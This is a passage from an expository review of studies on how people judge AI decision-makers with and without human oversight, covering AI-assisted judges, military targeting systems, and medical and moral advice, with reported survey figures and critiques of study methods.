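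The make-up of the samples may explain more. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found that the hybrid procedure closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. This fits the table above, where Black participants penalised the assisted judge on average and White participants hardly did. A sample that is one-third Black would then show a larger average penalty than one that matches the American population.

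Two earlier summaries of the same research report different racial patterns. Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an abstract based on about 4,800 observations, reports that Black participants saw a smaller gap between robot and human courts than White participants did. University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), based on more than 7,400, reports that Black participants considered hybrid courts less fair than White participants did. These findings are compatible, because people who don't think highly of human judges have less reason to object when a machine replaces one, or to feel reassured when a judge checks the machine. But Black participants in the bail and sentencing experiment gave judges slightly higher legitimacy ratings than White participants did (3.30 against 3.21), so distrust of judges can't be the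 whole explanation.

Older research is mixed too. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, describes one study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but not as fair as purely human ones. It also describes research in which people considered automated decisions fairer than human ones in high-impact legal cases. On balance, letting a judge make the final decision probably removes most of the fairness gap for the average American onlooker, and the remaining gap is small and unevenly spread.

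### How little review is enough

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues also had some participants read about a thorough review by the human judge and others about a brief one. Even the brief review closed the fairness gap. The researchers call the resulting danger "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

The judge in the other experiment who relied entirely on AI did lose legitimacy, so people notice when a human openly hands over the decision. They seem much less sensitive to the difference between a quick review and a careful one, though that difference may decide a defendant's case. Suppose an algorithm recommends jail because it has attached another man's conviction to the defendant's file. A judge who glances at the recommendation and signs will probably miss the mistake, which an hour's work on the case might reveal. If onlookers consider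 both procedures equally fair, a busy court faces no public pressure to spend the hour.

Evaluating the reviews separately may exaggerate this indifference, since many people would presumably prefer the thorough one if they saw both. But defendants and newspaper readers seldom learn how long the judge spent on the file.

Fairness ratings also don't measure how much the machine changes judges' decisions. In preliminary data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, Imai and Jiang (2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*) found that giving a judge a risk score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. An onlooker might be unable to distinguish that court from one where the score determined nearly every decision.

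### Where the machine enters the case

"AI-assisted judge" can describe somebody who uses AI to search for old cases or somebody who lets it draft the sentence. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, divided a judge's work into four stages, adapted from research on automation. For a bail hearing, they might look like this:

1. Information acquisition. The system collects the defendant's record, the relevant law and decisions in similar cases.
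2. Information analysis. It interprets the material and estimates the risk that the defendant will flee.
3. Decision selection. It ranks the options and puts detention ahead of bail.
4. Decision implementation. It writes up the order and submits it.

In 2021 the researchers asked 269 people in Lithuania how much automation at each stage would best ensure the fairest verdict in most cases. (The paper's introduction says 296, but its other figures fit 269.) The five answers ranged from manual to fully automated. For gathering information, 40% chose the intermediate level. Only 17% to 21% chose it for each of the other stages, where low automation was the most common answer.

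A regression that accounted for differences between respondents confirmed the drop after the first stage (p < 0.001). The last three stages did not differ reliably from one another. People seem to have distinguished mainly between finding material and doing anything further with it. One might have expected the drop to come later, since a judge who receives a risk estimate still decides what to do. In the eye-clinic experiments described above, patients did not measurably lose trust when AI highlighted features in a scan, which is arguably a form of analysis. Perhaps people regard the analysis of a retina as technical but the analysis of a defendant as part of judging.

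Barysė and Sarel suggest that people may simply be used to search engines. They also suggest that people worry about judges who form an opinion first and then look for evidence to support it, which a machine that gathers all the evidence could protect against. The survey cannot show which explanation is right.

Lawyers and other legal professionals differed from other respondents only on the implementation stage, where they wanted less automation by a further 0.29 points on the five-point scale. This may be because they know from experience how much depends on the wording of an order. The researchers also mention the possibility that lawyers who earn a living by influencing written judgments would rather not have a machine write them.

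Respondents came from university mailing lists, Facebook groups, a legal news site and personal contacts, so they are not a representative sample of Lithuanians. They also answered about all four stages in turn, which encouraged distinctions they might not make when reading about a single court. Despite these limits, the survey gives one reason why experiments on hybrid judges can produce different results. If one experiment's story suggests a tool that finds precedents and another's suggests a tool that recommends a sentence, participants are judging different arrangements under the same name.

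### A hearing before a machine

A machine's judgment can be made to seem fairer without requiring a human decision-maker. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether better procedure could close the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges. The AI would still decide the case, but people would get a hearing and a decision they could follow.

Their first experiment had 1,710 participants, sampled to match the American population on age, gender, race and politics. Everyone read about John Smith, who always lost. He was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller died of a heart attack during his robbery. The researchers independently varied three further features:

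- A human or an algorithm made the decision. For bail, for example, the story presented either one as highly accurate at predicting whether defendants would flee or reoffend.
- John either had a hearing or did not. Before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions.
- The decision was either interpretable or not. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so that anyone could work out how much each factor had counted. Otherwise the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe simply.

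Each person read one version and rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story. The table gives the average change in the rating:

| Change to the story | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Interpretable instead of uninterpretable decision | +0.305 | +0.295 |

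The results were almost the same in both experiments. Either improvement was worth about half of what the algorithm lost, so an algorithm that offered both came out level with a human who offered neither. For the second experiment the sum is

0.287 + 0.295 − 0.578 = 0.004

and a direct comparison of those two procedures found no statistically significant difference. This is another failure to find a difference, but a more informative one than the 264-person study could provide. The reported standard errors imply a margin of about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale, or roughly 0.11 standard deviations.

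But the comparison favours the machine, because the human judge gives John no hearing and no intelligible reasoning. Human judges also benefited from a hearing and intelligible reasoning. In the second experiment, the gap between human and algorithm was 0.52 points when neither offered a hearing and 0.65 when both did, an increase small enough to be chance. A hearing therefore improves ratings of an AI judge but doesn't narrow the gap with a human judge who also holds one. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia call their remedy "algorithmic offsetting", and it works only where the existing human procedure is worse. It might suit a court that now decides minor disputes on paper because hearings cost too much. It would help less where a defendant would otherwise get a proper hearing before a judge.

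In the first experiment, the gap was 0.35 points for the camera, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for manslaughter. The gap grew with the moral seriousness of the decision, but the increase was well within the range of chance. The researchers found no evidence that people object more to a machine when more is at stake, but with standard errors of about 0.24 on those differences, they could not rule out a fairly large effect.

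They also explored why people considered the algorithm less fair, using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another belief. If people rate algorithms as less fair only because they think algorithms make more mistakes, then people who rate a judge's accuracy the same should also rate its fairness the same, whether the judge is human or machine. For the bail story, beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the fairness gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0%, and beliefs about whether John felt able to voice his arguments for only 2.0%.

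If that is right, much of the objection is to a machine's expected performance, and it could shrink as people see better performance. But the researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs. Someone who dislikes robot judges may call them unfair and inaccurate for the same reason, in which case correcting the belief about accuracy would change little. The estimates depend on the strong assumption that no such common cause remains after accounting for people's general trust in legal authorities. Participants also doubted the algorithm's accuracy after reading that it was highly accurate, which suggests that such a cause may remain.

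A hearing before a machine is less misleading than a judge's sign-off, because nobody thinks a human made the decision. But it does not reduce the machine's influence, and it can be as much a formality as a signature. An algorithm could transcribe everything John says and give it no weight, and an onlooker who knew only that he had a hearing would probably still consider the procedure fairer.

Explanations can cause similar trouble when a human judge is involved. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release about research at University College Dublin, reports that explaining how the AI reaches decisions made people trust AI-assisted rulings more and less likely to intend to appeal an unfavourable one. Fewer appeals save time when the rulings are right, but if a ruling is wrong and the judge only glanced at the recommendation, an appeal may be the defendant's best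 chance of having somebody examine the case properly.

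## Human control over military AI

For choosing military targets, as for decisions in hospitals and courts, one proposal is to let AI recommend and a human decide. Participants in Bigman and Gray's studies objected strongly to a computer that ordered a drone strike, but the studies did not test a computer that only advised an officer.

The public's views may matter legally as well as politically. The Martens Clause in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions prohibits methods of warfare that offend the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite opinion polls as evidence of those dictates.

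*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes two looser arrangements that military writers recognise besides a human in the loop. With a human *on* the loop, a weapon acts by itself but a human can override it, so the weapon still has the decider role. With a human *out of* the loop, the weapon needs no human input.

Decision support systems advise military planners by giving them information, forecasts or recommendations. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) compare the risks of these systems with those of autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier can fire at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system kills people only if somebody acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that the distinction can blur, depending on how an army uses the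 systems.

### A survey in nine countries

The broadest recent evidence on what people accept comes from Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries for them between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The researchers had arranged the uses in a grid, with lethality on one side and the degree of automation on the other. The figures below are simple averages of the nine national averages:

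| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Analyse satellite images to find enemy supply routes: 5.27 | Recommend safe evacuation routes during combat: 5.15 | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications: 5.10 |
| Lethal | Identify potential targets for future air strikes: 5.05 | Suggest attack options during combat: 4.92 | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention: 4.51 |

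All six averages are above 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) Of the 54 national averages, only the British rating of the autonomous lethal system, 3.89, is below 4. These figures probably overstate acceptance a little, because the 12% or so of respondents who rated none of the six uses tended to be more opposed in principle to lethal autonomy. Most of them gave no ratings because they felt unable to judge.

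The autonomous lethal system came last in every country, and by more than its lethality or its autonomy would separately predict. Moving from "human in the loop" to "autonomous" lowered the average by 0.05 points for non-lethal uses. If it had lowered the lethal rating by the same amount, the autonomous lethal system would have scored

4.92 − (5.15 − 5.10) = 4.87

Its actual score was 4.51. The drop between the last two lethal uses ranged from 0.22 points in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany.

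Jungherr and colleagues explain the gap by a moral objection to machines that kill without human oversight. To measure that objection separately, they asked people whether machines should never decide about life and death without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether using lethal ones is morally unacceptable. They then estimated how this and other attitudes predicted the ratings. The table gives the difference in rating, in points, between people one standard deviation apart on each attitude, with the other attitudes, age, gender and education held constant:

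| Attitude | Average of all six uses | Autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as beneficial | +0.63 | +0.74 |
| Accepts the use of military force | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| Sees AI as risky | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Opposes lethal autonomy in principle | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Principled opposition was almost unrelated to the average of the six ratings, but it did predict lower ratings for the autonomous lethal system. This supports the moral explanation only to a degree, because a person's general opinion of AI predicted the rating of that system more than four times as strongly. Surprisingly, people who saw more risk in AI tended to give higher ratings. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people who consider AI dangerous want their own army to have it because other armies will. The survey measured everything at one time, so it cannot show which attitudes cause which.

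### What the survey shows about human approval

Only the autonomous lethal item mentions human intervention, so the grid doesn't prove that a human in the loop makes lethal AI acceptable. "Human in the loop" is the researchers' label. Respondents read that AI suggests attack options during combat, and had to guess whether an officer would study the suggestions, approve them automatically or never see them.

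The non-lethal row has the same problem. Respondents read that an AI system controls drones that jam enemy communications, but a human could still be supervising every flight. The 0.05-point drop therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to autonomy when nobody is killed, and the calculation above depends on that figure.

The tasks also differ, since suggesting an attack is not the same as carrying one out, and the AI destroys something only in the autonomous lethal item. Some respondents may have rated that item lower mainly because of the destruction, rather than the absence of a human. However, the item describes a *defence* system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have provoked more principled opposition. Each respondent also rated all six uses, which makes the differences between the uses easier to notice.

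A direct test would keep the task the same. One group would read about a system that destroys enemy units once an officer approves, and another would read about the same system acting without approval. The difference between their ratings would be the effect of the officer's approval.

Even if the absence of a human accounted for the entire drop of 0.41 points, the effect would be modest, at roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The gaps between officer and computer in Bigman and Gray's drone studies exceeded one standard deviation, but those studies compared two decision-makers and so measured something different. People in the survey also gave an average of 5.05 to AI that identifies targets for air strikes, although they weren't told that a human would check the targets. This is some evidence against the view that human approval is what makes lethal AI tolerable.

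### Trust in the weapon and blame for its operator

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans that varied how much of the work a human or a machine did. The experiments measured support for the use of force, trust in the system, and how much people blamed the drone's operator when a mistake killed civilians.

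The level of autonomy had little effect on whether people thought the system was reliable. But as the machine became more autonomous, interpersonal trust, the kind people usually place in one another, fell, and people blamed the operator less.

Keeping a human in control therefore preserves one kind of trust and leaves the operator with more of the blame. Neither effect means that people are more willing to support using force. Someone might trust a piloted drone more than an autonomous one, blame its pilot more if it hits a wedding, and still think the strike should not have happened.

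The finding on blame is reasonable if the operator really had more control. A pilot who picks the wrong building deserves more blame than a technician who switched on a machine that picked it. Blaming the operator is harder to justify when their control is mostly formal. In the driving experiments described earlier, people usually put most of the blame on the human. If onlookers judge weapons the same way, an operator with ten seconds to approve a strike may take much of the blame for the machine's mistake.

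When the operator is blamed less, the blame could pass to the commander who deployed the weapon or the company that built it. It could also disappear. Critics of autonomous weapons fear this "responsibility gap", in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths because no human could have foreseen or prevented them.

### Beliefs about error and responsibility

In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested whether two of these worries, error and responsibility, determine what people will accept. They asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-mandated operation against the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Intelligence reports pointed to a training camp in a village, and the commander could attack it with either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one drone by remote control, and a computer program would choose it for the other.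 Participants said which drone the commander should use, and anyone who answered "neither" then had to pick one.

The researchers randomly varied what people read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The paper gives the share who preferred the autonomous drone when there was no information about risk. The other shares in the table are approximate, calculated from its odds ratios:

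| Information about the drones | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Equal risk | 13% |
| Equal risk, and officers will be held accountable | 16% |
| Piloted drone modestly riskier | 61% |
| Piloted drone much riskier | 66% |

When people knew nothing about the risks, 93% wanted the human pilot, perhaps partly because they expected the machine to make more mistakes. A separate group of 300 people estimated the risk of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

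Correcting that belief made little difference, however. When participants read that the risks were equal, about 87% still chose the pilot, and the small difference from the first group disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to match the American population. Preferences changed substantially only when the machine was more accurate, and a modest advantage was enough for a majority to choose it.

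The forced choice helps explain this pattern, because even a slight preference for a human decides the answer when two drones are equally accurate. The 87% could therefore reflect a deep conviction or a mild inclination. The next group's answers suggest that the preference was mild for many people, because they gave it up for a modest reduction in the risk to civilians. It was evidently strong for others, since about a third chose the pilot even after reading that the piloted drone was much more likely to misidentify civilians. Some of them may have disbelieved or misread the figures, but this group is the most likely to hold an objection that better technology won't remove. One participant in the group without risk information wrote that killing "needs to be done by human hands".

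Keeping a human in control attracts support when the machine is no more accurate than the human, but most people stop supporting it once they know the machine is safer. The pilot in this experiment, however, chose the target without any machine advice, so the results compare human decisions with machine decisions. The experiment did not test how people would rate a pilot who approves a program's choice of target, which is the arrangement armies usually have in mind when they promise human control.

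Accountability mattered much less to people's choices. Telling participants that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful deaths did not reliably increase the preference for the autonomous drone (p = 0.48). That result alone is compatible with anything from a 30% fall in the odds of preferring the drone to a doubling, but the researchers repeated the comparison with a larger sample and again found no effect.

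This wasn't because people thought responsibility would be equally clear for both drones. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to hold somebody legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same about moral responsibility. People who gave these answers were no less likely than others to prefer the autonomous drone. When participants explained their choices in their own words, only 8 of the 216 who had no information about risk mentioned responsibility. Rosendorf and colleagues caution that a single sentence about accountable officers may have been too weak to reassure anyone.

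These results don't match well with the reasons people give in polls. Rosendorf and colleagues cite a 2020 Ipsos survey of people who opposed autonomous weapons, in which 66% said the weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable and 42% that they might malfunction. Malfunction was the least common of the three reasons, yet information about error changed people's choices in the experiment. People may cite a moral reason because it seems most respectable to them, or they may hold it sincerely but still think that reducing civilian deaths matters more.

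The moral reason did have some influence. In the survey of 1,037 people, 41% thought it less ethical for a program to kill somebody than for a pilot to, and they were more likely to prefer the piloted drone. Human dignity, a common theme in campaigns against autonomous weapons, seemed to matter less, as 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two drones.

The estimates of 55% and 37% also seem to conflict with Zwald and colleagues' finding that autonomy hardly affects trust in reliability. Joint evaluation could explain the conflict, since Rosendorf's 300 participants each estimated the risk for both drones, while Zwald's respondents may each have read about only one level of autonomy. The studies also measured different things, since reliability covers more than the risk of hitting civilians.

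*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from the Peace Research Center Prague (PRCP), describes a later experiment by the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about targeting risks had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall, which matches their high ratings in the nine-country survey.

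### Endorsing a principle and judging a system

Support for human control is much stronger in polls that ask about it in general than these experiments would suggest. In Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), a survey of 1,976 American adults on 25 February, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. The survey took place during a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on the military use of its systems, though 56% of respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute.

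Ipsos was questioning Americans for Jungherr and colleagues in the same weeks. On average those respondents gave 4.31 out of 7 to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, slightly *above* the midpoint. The two samples didn't hold opposite opinions, because the nine-country survey also asked people about the principle, and they endorsed it just as firmly. The table sets their average agreement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control beside their rating of the autonomous lethal system:

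| Country | Agreement with the principle (1 to 7) | Appropriateness of the system (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 |
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 3.89 |
| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 |

If people strictly applied the principle that machines should never kill by themselves, an average agreement of about 6 should go with an average appropriateness rating of about 2 for a machine that does. No country came close to that. Many respondents must have agreed with the principle and still rated such a machine as fairly appropriate.

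Some respondents may not have seen a contradiction. A defence system that destroys "enemy units" may make them think of a battery shooting down missiles rather than a machine deciding who lives and who dies. Others may think that a commander exercises human control by switching the system on. Lawyers and diplomats also disagree about whether human judgment can enter through a weapon's design or has to govern each attack. The survey format probably contributes too, since people tend to agree with the statements they are given, particularly ones that sound decent.

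People can also endorse human control in principle without having to accept its drawbacks. The Morning Consult question did not mention slower reactions, less accurate human operators or enemy weapons that act without waiting for human approval. Rosendorf and colleagues presented people with one of these drawbacks, and a majority then chose the autonomous drone.

Morning Consult found less support for limits on military AI when its questions were more practical. While 79% wanted a human to make the final decision, 62% opposed deploying AI-controlled weapons. That 62% included 49% who would allow research and 13% who would not. Another 21% favoured developing and deploying the weapons.

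The 79% may not be permanent, because three quarters of respondents to the same poll agreed that AI is *not yet* reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. At least 54% of the sample must have given both answers, since 79 and 75 add up to 154. The poll can't distinguish people who would always insist on a human from those who want one only until the machines improve. The drone experiment can to some extent, and there the first group was closer to a third than four fifths. The 79% may still be accurate, but it is a poor forecast of how people would react to a weapon with a better record than human pilots.

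The principle also does not specify how much the human has to do. An operator who reflexively approves every strike a weapon recommends would still satisfy the wording of the poll question. A US delegation to the international talks on autonomous weapons, quoted in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, argued that such an operator would exercise "little, if any, judgment over the use of force". Blanchard and Bruun similarly warn that people who rely too heavily on decision support can come to approve its recommendations passively.

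## Presenting the machine as an expert

In the drone experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues, most people stopped preferring the human pilot once they read that the computer program made fewer mistakes. This suggests that presenting a machine as an expert could make it acceptable without a human in the loop. Bigman and Gray tested this framing in two ways in Study 9, again using Jason's surgery, and it clearly worked in only one.

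### The same record, chosen and rated

In one version, 201 people chose whether Dr. Jones or HealthComp should decide about the operation. Some read that both had a success rate of 75%, and only 7% of them chose HealthComp. The rest read that Dr. Jones had a success rate of 75% and HealthComp 95%, and 72% of them chose HealthComp.

That left 28% who still wanted Dr. Jones, even though 25 out of 100 decisions like this one would turn out badly with him and only five with HealthComp. A similar share, about a third, kept the much riskier human pilot in the drone experiment.

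In the other version, each person read about only one decider, and 409 people remained after exclusions. All learned that doctors' decisions turn out well 75% of the time on average. They then read that either HealthComp or Dr. Jones had been making such decisions at the hospital for three years, with a success rate of 75% or 95%, and rated permissibility from 1 to 5.

This time the record had no statistically significant effect. Across both success rates, HealthComp averaged 2.49 and Dr. Jones 2.94, a gap of about 0.38 standard deviations. HealthComp with the 95% record scored 2.63, slightly below the 2.94 for Dr. Jones with an ordinary record, even though the machine's success rate was 20 percentage points higher. The difference in scores just misses significance (p = 0.067), so it doesn't prove that people prefer an average doctor to an expert machine.

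The paper greatly overstates one effect size here. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for, leaving aside variation due to the other factors. For a comparison of two deciders, it follows directly from the F statistic and the residual degrees of freedom:

partial η² = F / (F + df) = 14.36 / (14.36 + 405) = 0.034

Bigman and Gray's accepted manuscript and the published article both print 0.34, which looks like a misplaced decimal point. The identity of the decider explains about 3% of the variation, whereas 0.34 would mean about a third.

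The lack of a significant effect also does not rule out a useful one. If the four groups were about equal in size, the averages imply that the better record raised HealthComp's rating from about 2.35 to 2.63 and left Dr. Jones's unchanged. A rough 95% confidence interval for HealthComp's gain of 0.28 points runs from −0.02 to 0.58. The study was too small to tell whether expert framing does almost nothing, as at the bottom of that range, or closes almost the whole gap with an average doctor, as at the top.

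### Which comparison a patient makes

Choosing between Dr. Jones and HealthComp is a joint evaluation, while rating only one of them is a separate evaluation. Bigman and Gray attribute the different results to how noticeable the machine's advantage was, citing research by the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee and colleagues. A success rate of 95% is hard to interpret on its own because few people know what is normal for such decisions. Compared with a rate of 75%, it means 20 more good outcomes in every 100.

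This can't be the full explanation, because the people who rated HealthComp alone also read that doctors average 75%. But they could ignore that comparison and give HealthComp a low score on the principle that machines shouldn't make such decisions, whatever their record. People choosing a decider have to weigh their wish for a human against the child's chances, so some of the difference may come from the change of question. Asking people to rate the permissibility of both deciders side by side would help to settle this.

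Patients mostly make separate evaluations. Jason's parents would arrive at a hospital that uses HealthComp or at one that doesn't, and would be unlikely to see a table of success rates. The managers who buy the system and the regulators who approve it do see such tables. Expert framing may therefore persuade a hospital more easily than its patients, and a hospital convinced by the figures could be surprised when patients complain.

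A hospital could show patients both the doctor's and the machine's records and let them choose, which would bring them closer to joint evaluation. Study 9 suggests that many would choose the machine if its lead were large, though the study did not test a lead smaller than 20 points. Its participants were also onlookers, and Bigman and Gray acknowledge that the aversion might be weaker or stronger in a parent whose child needed the operation.

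### Giving the machine feelings

Expertise concerns what a machine can do, but people also object that machines cannot feel. Bigman and Gray tried to address that objection in Study 8. They had 240 people read that HealthComp would decide about Jason's surgery and then listen to a recording of it speaking. Some heard HealthComp say in a flat computer voice that it had no emotions, while others heard it say in an expressive voice that it could experience them.

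The expressive version raised ratings of HealthComp's capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95. Permissibility hardly moved, from 2.29 to 2.43 (p = 0.32).

A mediation analysis suggests that two opposite effects may have nearly cancelled out. Converted into points on the permissibility scale, its estimates are:

| Route | Effect on permissibility |
|---|---|
| HealthComp seems more able to think | +0.32 |
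| HealthComp seems more able to feel | +0.24 |
| Everything else about the expressive version | −0.42 |
| Total | +0.14 |

Bigman and Gray suspect that the negative part reflects the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a machine that seems almost human, but they did not measure unease. They also did not randomly assign beliefs about HealthComp's mind, and people who already approve of a machine may think it has more of a mind.

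Participants also saw the expressive HealthComp as far less able to feel than a human. In the study where Jason recovered, they rated Dr. Jones's capacity to feel at 4.03, more than twice their rating for the expressive HealthComp. The experiment therefore shows that making a machine seem slightly more emotional does little to increase acceptance. It doesn't test how people would react to a machine they believed had feelings, and a hospital that tried to create that belief would probably be deceiving its patients.

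### Success, current use and familiarity

Acceptance may also depend on whether people are used to the idea of a machine doing the job. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, surveyed nearly 300 Mechanical Turk workers in three groups about 18 kinds of decision, including sentencing criminals and choosing which advertisements to show. No personality measure or demographic characteristic consistently predicted who preferred computers. People's opinion of how well computers and humans handle complicated tasks predicted this more consistently, as did how much they had heard about computers making the decision in question.

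The researchers also told some participants that humans could override the computer and others that they could not. This made no reliable difference in any of the three surveys, even after the researchers added a reminder before each question. With about 50 people in each group, each survey could easily have missed a modest effect. The power to override a machine is also a weaker safeguard than a required sign-off. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that a human's authority over a machine reassures people by itself.

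Kramer and colleagues tested whether information changes preferences, using the example of kidney exchanges, in which patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Across two experiments, 177 participants said whether humans or computers should run such an exchange, read an article about the subject and then answered again. All of them read that either humans or computers could do the job. Some also read that computers were believed to achieve higher success rates, some that certain exchanges already used computers, and some both.

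On average, preferences moved 0.49 points towards computers on a five-point scale. The article with both additions had the largest effect. The article with only the claim about success did not produce a significant shift (p = 0.06), but the article with neither addition did. Kramer and colleagues suggested that seeing one piece of evidence had made some readers wonder why the other was missing. Chance is a simpler explanation, since each group had only about 44 people, and finding a significant shift for one article but narrowly missing significance for another doesn't show that their effects differed.

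A further experiment tested the success claim under more favourable conditions. After reading the plain article, 154 people imagined learning each piece of evidence from an authority they trusted. This time the success claim shifted preferences strongly (p < 0.001), and by more than the claim about current use. People moved 0.78 points towards computers when they heard only that exchanges already used them, but 0.29 points towards humans when they also heard that nobody yet had enough data to say whether computers did better. People apparently take current use as a sign of success, and it stops persuading them when they learn that success hasn't been shown.

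Success therefore had more influence when each person considered several kinds of evidence in turn, which resembles the result of Study 9. The comparison is loose because imagining a trusted authority's assurance differs from reading that something "is believed", the original article's wording.

### The same advice from a human and a machine

A hospital that gave up on letting HealthComp make decisions could still present it as an expert adviser. Most people in Study 7 wanted Dr. Jones to have its advice, but the study did not offer a human adviser as an alternative. Two of the four studies by Myers and Everett, with 1,008 and 1,030 participants in Britain, compare human and machine advisers.

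Participants read about moral dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find and kill everyone in hiding. An adviser then recommended an answer and gave a one-sentence reason. Some participants read that their advisers were human experts with extensive training, and others read that theirs were AI systems built on the latest advances in machine learning. The recommendations and reasons were the same for both, so any average difference in trust came from the description of the adviser.

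People trusted the AI advisers less in both studies and were less willing to rely on them for other issues. The size of the gap in trust can be estimated from the reported statistics:

Study 1: d ≈ 2 × √(41.75 / 1004) = 0.41

Study 2: d ≈ 2 × √(50.07 / 1026) = 0.44

These estimates use each person's average over two dilemmas, which makes them slightly larger than estimates from a single rating. Even so, the preference for the human was moderate, and people tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the midpoint of the scale.

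Participants also said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice than for following the same advice from a human. This effect was smaller, roughly 0.2 standard deviations, but it matters for a doctor because, if Jason dies, onlookers may judge Dr. Jones more harshly for listening to HealthComp than for listening to a colleague.

A machine that gives good advice may not get full credit for it. Myers and Everett conclude that people are more likely to see good advice as a fluke when it comes from an AI, since even those who agreed with the advice expected less agreement in future. Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, expressed a similar reluctance. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer."

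People may also distrust machines because of how they expect them to reason. Myers and Everett's participants expected AI to be utilitarian, judging actions by their overall consequences. In another of their studies, 377 people saw four advisers without being told which were human. When asked which was most likely to be an AI, nearly half (48.5%) picked the adviser who always recommended sacrificing one person to save more. Participants gave their highest trust ratings to the adviser who never recommended it.

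If this is part of the objection, a success rate doesn't address it. A parent who fears that HealthComp treats Jason as a number may not be comforted by a higher success rate. In University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, one of the researchers says that trust also depends on whether people are comfortable with a machine's moral reasoning. But the expectation can't explain everything. When the researchers accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, recommending a sacrifice reduced trust in human advisers more than in AI ones. People may judge humans more harshly for being calculating because they expect it less from them.

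### A newspaper ethicist and GPT-4

One-sentence reasons reveal little of what an AI can do. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used much fuller advice. They took 20 readers' dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer them too. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies as an example, so that differences in style would not dominate the comparison. All the dilemmas appeared after the model's release, so it had probably not seen the published answers.

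In a pilot study, 100 online participants, 69 business students and 17 academics and clergy with expertise in ethics judged advice from the AI and Appiah without knowing who had written it. Those who rated one piece of advice at a time found the AI's and Appiah's about equally useful. The AI's advice scored 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48), so any advantage for Appiah was probably small. Those who saw both pieces together preferred the AI's 57% of the time. The experts chose it in 55.5% of cases, but there were too few experts to establish a preference either way.

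These results fit earlier research. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, American adults compared pairs of moral arguments, assuming that humans had written them all. Meincke and colleagues report that people rated GPT-4's arguments higher than philosophy students'.

The main experiment then varied what 642 people knew:

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring AI |
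|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with sources named | 46.8% |
| The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with sources hidden | 53.7% |

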